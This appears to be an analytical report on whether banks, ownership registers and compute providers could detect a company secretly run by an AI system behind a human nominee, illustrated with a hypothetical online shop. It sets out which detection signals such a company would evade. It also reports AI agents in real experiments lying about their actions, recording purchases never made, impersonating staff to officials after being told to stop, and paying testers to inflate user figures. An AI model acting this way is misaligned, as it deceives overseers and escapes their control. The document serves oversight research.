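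Suppose Larkfield, whose customers are mostly households, receives four payments of exactly $20,000 from a foreign company. The software flags them, and at a large bank up to three teams may review the alert. The first team dismisses obvious false alarms. Its members are often new graduates working abroad, under pressure to clear many alerts. A former investigator told Redhead that the job was "like drinking from a fire hose". The second team looks more closely and may ask Larkfield to explain the payments. The most experienced investigators handle whatever remains and can recommend a report.

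Analysts compare the payments with the customer's file. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), the file can include the company's industry, notes from when it opened the account, earlier alerts and information about its beneficial owners. The analysts then close the alert, keep watching the account or escalate the case. They would probably close the alert if Larkfield sent them a contract to supply pans to a foreign hotel chain. An AI system running Larkfield could presumably send such a contract and an explanation as easily as Anna could.

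The FFIEC manual calls the decision to file a report "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank doesn't have to confirm that a crime took place, which is a job for the police. The 30-day filing deadline starts only once a review has found the activity suspicious, because software also flags innocent events such as an inheritance or a house sale. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (October 2025) confirms that banks need not record why they decided against filing. An analyst who cleared the payments but found Larkfield's owner puzzling might therefore leave no note for the next analyst.

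### How often alerts are wrong

Redhead estimates that between about 70% and 95% of alerts are false alarms, and that between 2% and 10% lead to a report. According to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), a review of the research, the share of false alarms can exceed 98%.

The banks surveyed in *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the US bank trade group the Bank Policy Institute, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. They employed over 14,000 people on these and related duties. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up a median of 4% of the reports. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about one alert in 600 led to any follow-up, though this is only a rough estimate because some reports don't begin with an alert.

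The number of reports has grown since then. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) puts it at 4.8 million, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower count for the calendar year, about 4.1 million, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.19 million. Other businesses, such as casinos and money transfer firms, must also file.

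Investigators use these reports heavily, but mostly to support cases they have already opened. FinCEN reports that in fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, originated from a filing under the bank secrecy laws. About nine in ten of those filings were suspicious activity reports. The main suspect appeared in at least one filing in 88.6% of the investigations, though that figure includes reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks file whether or not they suspect anything. The IRS also takes part in teams across 94 federal court districts that meet regularly to search the reports for leads.

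A report about Larkfield might therefore sit in FinCEN's database until somebody investigated Ella, the student nominee, for another reason. The report would then help by linking her to the company and its payments. It is hard for outsiders to judge how often this happens. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank and longstanding critic of the system, complains that FinCEN has not published all the data needed to evaluate it.

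Redhead attributes the high error rate mainly to the difficulty of the task. Banks learn what fraud looks like when victims report it, but money launderers, as one specialist put it, "don't leave a calling card", and the authorities rarely tell banks which of their reports were right. Each bank also sees only its own part of a scheme that may run through several. Banks would know even less about hidden AI control, since they have no confirmed cases on which to base a rule.

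### A lawful business may leave nothing to find

A US bank has no duty to report Larkfield's payments to wholesalers, couriers and the tax office merely because an AI system ordered them. Ella's false statement that she owns the company may well be an offense, but it doesn't show up in the payments.

The duty to report payments that are out of character for a customer comes closest to covering AI control, because it doesn't require the bank to suspect a particular crime. But if an AI system has run Larkfield since the account opened, the bank will treat the system's habits as normal for the company. A change would be easier to see if Anna had run the company for five years before leaving it to the AI. Larkfield might then start switching suppliers more often, for example, but it might also do that if Anna hired a better purchasing manager.

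Machine learning can reduce false alarms, but it probably wouldn't help here. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes a model that removed 80% of the false alerts in real data from a bank while keeping over 90% of the true ones. However, the true alerts were those that investigators had judged suspicious, so a model trained on their decisions would presumably give a tidy seller of kitchen equipment a low score. The bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* tested closing its lowest-scoring alerts automatically, with a separate team to check them. Banks have been fairly slow to adopt such models, and *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) describes replacing rules with machine learning as more an aspiration than a reality.

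Monitoring has a better chance if the company commits crimes, because stolen money comes from victims, who complain. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 survey of emerging risks, warns that AI could make even these crimes harder to detect by producing payments that closely resemble normal business. It also describes hypothetical AI agents that recruit and manage people who lend their bank accounts to criminals. Some of its scenarios draw on real cases, but it presents fully automated laundering as a potential risk. In all the scenarios, human criminals direct the AI. A bank that caught an AI-controlled company laundering money could report the payments and close the account while still assuming that a person was responsible.

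### Nine signals

Banks have information besides payments, including identity documents, login records and conversations with staff. The table lists nine signals that a bank uses or could use. No source reports testing any of them on an AI-controlled company, so everything in the last column is inference.

| Signal | What it can detect in human cases | Evidence from human cases | Under hidden AI control |
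|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or synthetic identity | An owner who does not exist or is someone else | Police cases and a central bank's figures | Persists if the owner is invented; vanishes if the owner is real |
| Face and liveness checks | An applicant using another person's face | Police cases, including some in which the checks failed | Persists if someone fakes the face; vanishes if a real nominee appears |
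| Device and location | Someone other than the owner using the account, or one user behind several accounts | FATF lists both as warning signs | Weakens as honest firms let software log in |
| Typing and timing patterns | A stranger or a program using the account | Inference | Weakens quickly, for the same reason |
| Shared addresses or nominees | Several companies with one hidden controller | Investigators' experience with nominees; inference for addresses | Persists for a network; vanishes for a single company |
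| Owner who does not fit the business | A nominee | Staff alerts, which lead to reports more often than software alerts | Persists with Ella; mostly vanishes with Anna |
| Unexplained source of funds | Criminal money | Part of the test for filing a report | Persists at first; weakens once sales pay the bills |
| Circular payments | Laundering or invented sales | A standard type of monitoring rule | Persists if the company makes them; honest trade needs none |
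| No salaries or personal spending | A company that exists only on paper | Inference | Persists with Ella, but many honest firms share it; vanishes with Anna |

### Forged identities and faces

Many banks let customers open an account remotely by photographing an identity document and filming their face. A liveness check then tries to establish that the camera is filming a live person rather than a photograph or recording. Deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or audio that imitate a real person) threaten both steps. FATF describes criminals in one country who combined details from stolen documents with their own to create "hybrid" identities, then used them to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition.

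The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that face-swapping software lets fraudsters open accounts and borrow money under synthetic identities. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, has issued guidance on the same problem. According to PXL Vision, a company that sells identity checks, FINMA considers manipulated videos and forged documents increasingly difficult to detect. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) reports that Eric Huber, a security expert at TD Bank, demonstrated how cheaply a criminal could defeat such checks.

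The available figures suggest that successful cases are still uncommon. In July 2025 the governor of the Bank of Italy, Fabio Panetta, cited about 250 fake accounts among 500,000 opened online, or one in 2,000, according to Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC*. The figure covers deepfakes and other false identities, and excludes any accounts that went undetected. KPMG (2026) surveyed 48 banks in 16 countries and found that deepfakes and generative AI were not yet prevalent in scam cases. The survey covers scams in general, so it is weaker evidence about account opening. Keesing Technologies and PXL Vision sell products in this field and have a commercial reason to stress the danger.

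Dutch police said in December 2025 that a suspect had used stolen documents and deepfakes to open 46 bank accounts in other people's names. iProov (2026), another seller of identity checks, describes what appears to be the same case, involving the bank ABN AMRO. Border police stopped the man and found debit cards, PINs and dozens of fake identity documents in his car. Security cameras had filmed him depositing large sums of cash into the accounts. The court had not reached a verdict by March 2026.

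Much of that evidence existed because a human had to carry cards and cash around. An AI system would have to hire someone to do this, though an online shop such as Larkfield might not need it done. The face check matters only if the named owner is fake. Ella has a genuine passport and would appear on camera as herself, so even a perfect liveness check would accept her.

### Logins and shared nominees

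Banks also record where a login comes from and which device the customer used. According to FATF, some national agencies that collect suspicious activity reports look for internet addresses that don't match the customer's profile, and for supposedly unrelated parties who use the same device. If Ella lived in Ohio while a computer in a foreign data center sent all of Larkfield's instructions, her bank might notice. The bank could also link Larkfield to thirty other companies if the same computer operated all their accounts.

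But honest companies produce similar records. A bookkeeper may log in for thirty clients from one office, and accounting software often runs in a data center. Login records can show that the owner is not the one operating the account, but the bank would still have to find out who or what is.

Typing and timing raise the same difficulty. A bank could measure the rhythm of a customer's typing, or notice that Larkfield pays every invoice two seconds after receiving it, even at four in the morning. These signs might be good evidence of automation, but they would be much weaker evidence that no human directs the company, because an owner can set up automatic payments and still make all the important decisions. The bank would also have no typing to measure if software sent it payment instructions directly.

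Shared nominees are more informative, because they can expose a whole network to a bank just as they can in a company register. But if a nominee's ten companies used ten different banks, each bank would see only one. A voluntary US program lets financial institutions share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorism. More than 7,200 institutions have registered, according to FinCEN, but only about 65,000 reports, roughly 1.4% of the total, mentioned the program in fiscal 2025. Hidden AI control without any suspected crime might not qualify for sharing under the program. Shared addresses are probably a poorer clue than shared nominees, because corporate service providers lend the same address to many honest clients.

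### What the owner knows and the money shows

Bank employees seem to be much better than software at picking out suspicious customers. Practitioners interviewed by Redhead estimated that 50% to 60% of alerts from front-office staff lead to a report. The figure for software alerts is 2% to 10%. Staff apply some common sense before they raise an alert, and several police officers and regulators thought the resulting reports contained more useful detail.

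A bank employee who talked to Ella for ten minutes might realize that she knew nothing about Larkfield's wholesalers. Such a conversation may be the best chance any bank has of noticing a company like hers, but an online business that never handles cash gives its bank few reasons to have one. Anna would be harder to catch, because she has met the wholesalers and might mention that she uses AI a lot.

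Banks can also check whether a customer's business is real. FATF describes a case in which a bank noticed payments of abnormal size, number and timing and asked the company for photographs of its premises. Image-analysis software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious. Larkfield could pass this check with a genuine photograph of a warehouse full of frying pans, because its business is real.

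The source of the start-up money may be a better clue. If Ella earns very little, the bank could ask where the first $40,000 came from, and a true answer could lead to the person who set up the AI system or gave it money. The question becomes less useful once Larkfield has been trading for a year, because its sales then explain its funds. A bank would therefore have to ask early, when it knows least about the customer.

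Circular payments are a known sign of money laundering or invented sales. A bank would still be able to see them if an AI system controlled both Larkfield and its supposed suppliers and moved money among them. Ordinary corporate groups also move money between their companies, so the bank would have to ask whether any real goods changed hands. Even if it got a clear answer, it would learn only that the companies had the same controller, not whether that controller was an AI system.

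The absence of salaries and personal spending is a more relevant signal, because human controllers usually want to live on the money eventually. An analyst who saw that Larkfield paid no human except Ella might reasonably ask who benefited. But many one-person companies have no payroll, some owners live on another income, and a founder may take her profits through an account at a different bank. This signal would also miss Anna, who takes her profits in the usual way. Investigators might learn more from what Larkfield buys for itself, especially computing.

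### A hundred companies among ten million

Even a good alert produces mostly false alarms when the companies it is meant to catch are very rare. Suppose a country has 10 million companies, of which 100 are under hidden AI control. The share under such control, called the base rate, is then one in 100,000. Suppose also that an alert catches 80% of those 100 companies and mistakenly flags 2% of the rest. These numbers are all invented, and 80% is probably generous.

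The alert would find 80 AI-controlled companies and wrongly flag about 200,000 others. A flagged company would therefore have about a 1 in 2,500 chance (0.04%) of being AI-controlled, which is 40 times the chance for a company picked at random but still very low.

If ordinary companies automated their payments and 20% of them triggered the same alert, the alert would still find 80 AI-controlled companies, but false alarms would rise to about 2 million. The chance that a flagged company is AI-controlled would fall to one in 25,000. The alert would be less useful because ordinary companies would behave more like AI-controlled ones.

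A second signal can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears in AI-controlled companies than in others. A signal that appears in half of the AI-controlled companies and 1% of the rest has a likelihood ratio of 50. Going back to the 2% alert, one multiplies the odds:

- Odds after the first alert: 80 to 200,000, or 1 to 2,500
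- Odds after both signals: 50 × (1 to 2,500) = 1 to 50
- Chance that a company showing both is AI-controlled: 1 in 51, or about 2%

| | AI-controlled companies flagged | Other companies flagged | Chance that a flagged company is AI-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert, triggered by 2% of ordinary companies | 80 | About 200,000 | About 0.04% |
| The same alert, triggered by 20% of them | 80 | About 2 million | About 0.004% |
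| The 2% alert plus an independent second signal | 40 | About 2,000 | About 2% |

A 2% success rate is close to what banks already accept, since it matches the bottom of Redhead's range for the share of alerts that lead to a report. The comparison is loose, because a report records only a suspicion. The second signal improves the success rate but misses half of the companies that the first one found. A third signal of the same strength would raise the rate to about 50%, but it would leave only 20 of the original 100 companies.

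It is also difficult to find signs that are independent of each other. Robotic typing and instant payments are both signs of automation, so an honest firm with automatic payments could easily show both, and the second would add little. Robotic typing and an owner who cannot explain her business would be a better pair. Even these might not be fully independent, because owners who automate everything may know less about the details.

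The workload alone would not rule out such a search. If each alert took half an hour, 200,000 alerts would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 full-time employees. The surveyed US banks handled 80 times as many alerts in 2017. Recognizing the one AI-controlled company among 2,500 would be harder, because its account might look much like the others if it traded honestly. A bank would also struggle to justify the cost of looking for something that no rule requires it to report.

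### When honest companies use agents too

The increase from 2% to 20% is invented, but banks and payment companies are already building accounts for software. In September 2026 Ant International, a payments group with roots in China, introduced a business account that an AI agent can hold, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). Ant verifies which agent is using the account and monitors its activity, and the business that owns the agent can intervene. Ant also promises to cover all losses if the agent misreads an instruction or is tricked by a malicious prompt. The agents can pay each other as little as $0.000001, so one dollar could fund a million payments. A rule that flags large numbers of small payments as suspicious would make little sense for such a customer.

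Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, reports that Ant has begun working with Mastercard and Visa on a common way to recognize trusted agents, using the know-your-agent credentials that some reformers favor. He also cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could arrange as much as $5 trillion of consumer spending worldwide by 2030. These product launches show that agents can now make ordinary payments with a bank's or payment company's approval. Neither the launches nor the forecasts show what share of businesses let agents do this, so the 20% in the example could be years away or fairly close.

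Two speakers at a banking conference in June said that banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*). If banks keep their current rules, analysts will spend more of their time on honest companies whose software makes many transactions. Thomson Reuters expects a related problem in reporting, where AI agents could greatly increase the number of suspicious activity reports without giving investigators more useful information.

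When customers moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, bank monitoring rules still reflected customers' old habits. Some banks found that cash rules suddenly produced far fewer alerts, while cases involving "unusual" digital activity increased, according to Redhead. Banks can adjust their rules after such a shift, but if they raise the threshold for automated activity because honest firms now exceed it, they will also stop flagging many AI-controlled companies.

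Signals about the owner should stay useful for longer than signals about automation. However many agents Larkfield uses, people will still expect its owner to know roughly what it sells and to care what happens to the profits. For now, that expectation helps a bank notice Ella. It will help less if many honest owners come to rely on AI as much as Anna does, because they may give a bank employee equally vague answers about their wholesalers.

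## What AI-run businesses have shown so far

How much an owner needs to know about a business depends partly on how much of it an AI system can run alone. Since 2025, a few companies have put AI systems in charge of small businesses and published the results, which give some evidence of what such a system can do without human help and what traces it leaves. None of these experiments tested whether bank identity checks or ownership registers could detect an AI system in control, because the operators did not hide what they were doing.

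### Project Vend

The longest-running experiment started in an office lunchroom in San Francisco. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop there for about a month. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems in real businesses, built the equipment and kept the fridge stocked. The AI lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

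Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The shopkeeper now had software for tracking customers, a record of what its stock had cost, a web browser and a tool for requesting payment in advance. It still could not make payments itself, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

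Anthropic found that the shopkeeper did much better when it had to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped much less. The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused.

The agents still needed "a great deal of human support", according to Anthropic. People delivered the goods and corrected the agents' bad decisions. Both agents were ready to agree on a price months ahead for a large onion purchase, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper, which had no authority to hire anyone, also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, less than California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock,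 according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

Many of these failures happened because customers knew they were dealing with an AI and enjoyed tricking it. Customers of a company under hidden AI control would have less reason to try, so the experiment may understate how well the same system would do if nobody knew about it, though that is an inference.

By June 2026, Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, was saying of the office vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), though he has an interest in saying so. The same article describes an Andon Labs agent that bought supplies for a conference at the request of about 25 Fortune journalists. It refused a request backed by a forged letter, but it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when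 they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson admitted the agent does well with one task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna could "do whatever it wanted with it", the company wrote in a post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Andon Market opened on April 1, 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI*. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice after 13 days, reports growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club.

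The finances have since looked worse. A talk-show discussion summarized in NBC Palm Springs' *AI may be in charge but its performance review says needs improvement* (2026) put the losses at roughly $62,000 by early August. That is a weak source, but the news site SFGate also found the shop empty of customers and losing money fast when it visited in September, according to Slashdot's summary. The shop was still operating in November, according to Quinn.

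PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna originally used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and a smaller Google model for speech. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on December 2, shows a tablet in the shop that identifies Luna as Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November. It is too early to tell whether the newer model runs the shop better.

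Luna's hiring is the part most relevant to whether an AI system could recruit nominees. Luna advertised jobs, held interviews of five to 15 minutes and made offers to about half of the applicants, according to RetailWire's *AI store managers better than humans*. It did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that this would confuse them and put off good candidates. An AI system can therefore recruit strangers, and may have an ordinary commercial reason not to disclose that it is an AI. But a shop assistant's job is much easier to explain to an applicant than a nominee's, and no source reports an AI system hiring someone to pose as a company's owner.

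In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that humans reviewed it and carried it out. People therefore made the final decision on at least one important matter in a shop advertised as AI-run.

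Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained food and outdoor seating permits, and advertised for baristas. By May 11 the café had made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. Some of the sales probably depended on the café's fame, which a secret business could not count on. For example, one start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months.

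Mona's ordering was poor. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. An Andon Labs employee told Brooks that the likely cause was the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time, because Mona could no longer take old orders into account once they fell outside it.

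*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that a company employee who lives nearby handles the cash register and technical problems but rarely comes by. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities, Lichtenberg reports. Officials can thus examine an AI-run business closely and find nothing wrong, although in this case they could easily find out who owned it.

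### An app and a company generator

In July 2026 Bottleneck Labs gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol an existing business and 24 hours to make it grow. According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the agent received an iPhone app with 61 users, full access to a computer, an email address, $250 in a bank account and $100 on a virtual card. The business ended with 66 users and no new revenue.

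The agent was good at working on the app's code but bad at finding customers. Bot-detection software blocked many of its attempts to advertise. When one such check kept it off a patients' forum, it asked the founder to post on its behalf, and he agreed. In the last 12 hours it changed the app's price six times. It also arranged for 50 paid testers to install the app and gave them an incentive to buy it, which would have made the user numbers look better without bringing in real customers.

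Bottleneck Labs reports a headline loss of $447, which is more than the $350 the agent had. The agent's balances fell to $250.50, and the $99.50 difference is exactly what the testers cost. The other $347.50 must come from outside those balances, perhaps from costs that Bottleneck Labs paid separately. The $99.50 is therefore the better measure of what the agent did with its cash.

Even that one purchase was difficult. The bank's card service was broken, the login for the virtual card had expired, and the agent lacked the credentials for a bank transfer. Most of these obstacles were technical faults or gaps in the setup that a controller with more time could probably fix, so they are weak evidence that identity checks would stop an AI system.

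NanoCorp, a start-up launched by Pierre-Louis Biojout, sells a service that uses AI agents to set up businesses. A "CEO" agent passes tasks to specialized agents, which can build a website, set up payment links, answer email and look for customers. Journal du Net's *NanoCorp* (2026) describes a test in September with an invented business whose service was to check whether AI agents can find and understand a company's website. The journalists supplied the idea and a pitch written by another AI tool. NanoCorp's agent looked for competitors, asked questions, suggested prices and a sales strategy, and then planned the site's design and features.

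NanoCorp claims that its users created more than 6,000 autonomous companies in a month. The figure probably counts projects on the platform rather than registered companies, since a website with a payment link is not necessarily a registered company, and the journalists described their own as fictitious. If so, it is little help in estimating how many AI-run companies a register or bank might come across, though it suggests that plenty of people want to try running one.

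### Which human help the law required

No experiment shows an AI system starting and running a company without human help. But much of the help in these experiments was a precaution or a convenience, which someone trying to hide an AI-controlled company could leave out or buy. The table separates this kind of help from what the law requires. The entries in the last column are inferences.

| What humans supplied | Did the law require it? | Could a hired nominee supply it? |
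|---|---|---|
| A legal owner to make contracts and employ staff | Yes, because an AI system is not a legal person | Yes, by forming a company |
| A named person to open the bank account | Yes, under KYC rules | Yes, with a genuine passport |
| Formalities for a shop lease | Yes | Yes, and an online seller may need no shop |
| Approval of purchases in Project Vend | No, this was Anthropic's precaution | Not needed |
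| Review of Luna's dismissal of a worker | Probably not | Not needed |
| Making coffee and stocking shelves | No, but the agents had no bodies | Yes, or by ordinary employees |
| Starting money, computer and software accounts | No, but the agents could not start without them | Perhaps, though a nominee may have little money |

Luna claimed to have signed the shop's lease, but the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS. Andon Labs is also the formal employer of the staff at the shop and the café. It guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone, though the company qualified this promise with "For now", according to Lichtenberg. The law requires every employee to have a legal employer, but that employer need not be an AI laboratory that oversees the AI manager.

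Most of the legal requirements come at the start, and one person could meet nearly all of them in a few days. Ella, the student who acts as Larkfield's nominee, could form the company, open its account and sign for a warehouse before the AI system sold its first frying pan. After that, she might not have to do much until the next annual filing or until the bank asked a question. Checks are most effective at these points, especially if she has to explain the business as well as prove her identity.

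*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company post saying that Mona applied for outdoor seating through a Swedish police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identity Swedes use for banking and public services. The police sent back the first application, which included Mona's own sketch of a street it had never seen, but eventually granted the permit. If the site had required BankID, a human would have had to log in, or at least lend Mona a login.

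Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, because it expected officials to reply faster to a human. After the company told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name, PYMNTS reports. This is the clearest example in these experiments of an AI system using real people's names to deal with an authority, although it did not involve hidden control of a company, since Andon Labs openly owned the café.

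### Laboratory tests of money and identity

Researchers have also tested some of the necessary abilities separately. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents can copy themselves to other computers and keep running there. The tasks included obtaining money and passing know-your-customer (KYC) identity checks, since an agent would need to do both to rent computers. The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also run Anthropic's first shop. Given ten attempts at each task, it succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but the models struggled with the KYC checks.

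In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. Both results are out of date, since they came before several generations of models. They also measure skills in simulated settings, where no real bank is trying to catch a fraud. The finding about identity checks matters little for Larkfield, since Ella would complete the checks herself.

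### The traces they left

The failures in these experiments were easy to notice. Mona sent suppliers messages headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel mistaken orders, wrote to baristas outside working hours and ordered so many strange things that the staff put them on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame". Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan after a mistake with a website's country menu. An investigator who talked to the staff or suppliers of either business would soon have heard about its AI manager.

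A bank would have seen much less. Ten orders from one supplier in two days might suggest a disorganized owner, and the eggs would appear only as a payment to a wholesaler. The people most likely to notice an AI manager were employees, job applicants and suppliers, who normally have no reason to report it to a bank or a registrar. Officials who receive applications might notice too, but the police in Stockholm apparently didn't take Mona's bad drawing as a sign of an AI manager.

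Records written by the agents could mislead an investigator. Luna lied about what it did in the shop, according to the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. The agent that bought supplies for the Fortune journalists recorded purchases it had not made. Bank statements and suppliers' invoices would be more reliable evidence of what an AI-controlled company had done, although they would not show who or what decided to do it.

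Clues that depend on an AI system's incompetence will probably disappear as the systems improve. Project Vend went from losing money to mostly making it within months, after it got better models, tools and instructions. Petersson thinks that an AI system can already run a vending business and could run something like Walmart in about two years. The Walmart forecast is very bold, given Andon Market's results. Larkfield would be harder to run than a vending business but easier than Walmart. It sells pans, which don't spoil, and needs no counter staff, but it would have to find customers online, where Bottleneck Labs' agent did badly.

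A system trying to hide would also behave differently from one in a public experiment. It would have reason to order cautiously, avoid odd emails and use a human for anything conspicuous. It is unknown whether current systems could keep this up for years, and experiments designed to expose failures are a poor way to find out. A more direct test would be to mix Andon Market's bank records with those of ordinary small shops and ask experienced analysts to identify which are Andon Market's.

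None of these accounts reports a confirmed case of an AI system secretly controlling a company. This is only weak evidence that no such company exists, because the accounts cover businesses whose operators wanted publicity. If an AI system ran an honest company from behind someone like Ella, the company would probably appear as an ordinary small business in every official statistic.

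## Whether computing purchases and AI developers' records would reveal the controller

Whoever supplies the AI system's computing might know more about Larkfield than any registrar or bank. Arbel and colleagues write, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." Somebody has to buy or rent computers, or pay a developer for access to a model. The supplier will usually have a customer's name and a means of payment on file.

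### What suppliers can see

Suppose the AI system that runs Larkfield is a commercial model, used through an account with its developer. The developer knows who opened the account, which card is charged and how much the account uses the model. It also processes every instruction and reply, and can read them later if it stored them. The developer's records on Larkfield might include the messages to Ella and the system's reasons for changing wholesalers in March, and a bank has no comparable records. If several years of these records showed no direction from a human, that would be strong evidence of AI control, though not quite proof, since someone could have given orders through a second account.

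A cloud provider, which rents out computers, sees much less. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that providers charge for chips by the hour, so they know which chips a customer used and for how long. But confidentiality terms keep them from looking at the customer's work, and some sell services that make it technically impossible to do so. Providers cannot always tell whether a customer is training a new model or running a finished one.

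| How the AI system runs | Who sees the account and payments? | Who sees the volume of use? | Who sees the instructions and replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's computers | The developer | The developer | The developer, if it stores them |
| As a downloaded model on rented computers | The cloud provider | The cloud provider | Normally only the customer |
| As a downloaded model on the customer's own computers | The hardware seller, at the time of purchase | Only the customer | Only the customer |

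The payer's name could be the most useful detail. If the founder who set up the AI system pays with his own card, the developer's billing record names a human who appears in neither the ownership register nor the bank's file. If Larkfield pays, the account leads back to Ella, but investigators can at least learn from the company's bank statement which developer to ask. Both points are inferences, and a reseller between the payer and the developer could keep investigators from connecting them, because the developer might then know only the reseller.

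### Customer checks for computing

Egan and Heim proposed that US computing providers check their largest customers much as banks check theirs. The checks would apply once a customer's chips had performed a set number of calculations. They suggested initially setting this threshold at the number needed to train a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of projects. Providers would track each customer's total, issue warnings at perhaps 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the checks.

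To pass, a company would have to name its directors and all its beneficial owners and explain broadly what it wanted the computing for. The provider would compare the answers with government registries, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Possible grounds for a report include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than the leading models need.

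Larkfield would never come close to the threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. At $3,000 a month, Larkfield would need almost 1,400 years to spend that much. Their scheme was also designed for training and does not cover the computing needed to run a finished model, which is the only kind of computing Larkfield uses.

In a footnote, they do briefly consider AI systems as customers, imagining a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing so that it can copy itself. They propose making sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This might stop an AI system that has no company, but Larkfield would pass this check because it is a legitimate legal entity.

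Egan and Heim acknowledged that customers could hide behind shell companies. They hoped that US ownership reporting, due to start in January 2024, would reduce the problem, but the Treasury has since exempted domestic companies. They also expected companies to have their owners' details ready because their banks already ask for them. Larkfield would therefore probably give the provider the same false answer it gave the bank. Egan and Heim also suggested spot checks by a government team, which might work for a few very large customers but could hardly cover every online shop that uses AI.

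### The US rule for cloud providers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks, which would make US cloud providers identify and keep track of their foreign customers, according to *Know Your Cloud Customer*, a law firm's note by a different Egan, with Simon and colleagues (2024). BIS, the Commerce bureau in charge of the rule, would extend the duty to providers' foreign resellers. Providers would also have to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

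The department does not appear to have finished the rule. The AI law database AGORA lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked one of the two executive orders behind the rule.

More recently, the department has worked on chip exports. In March 2026 BIS withdrew a final rule that would have replaced parts of an earlier export framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026) describes what seems to be the same rule, which would have required US approval for exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. A cloud provider would not learn who controls Larkfield from an export rule of this kind. It might not learn this from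 the 2024 proposal either, even if that became law, because a Delaware company owned by a student in Ohio is not a foreign customer.

### What OpenAI found in its own records

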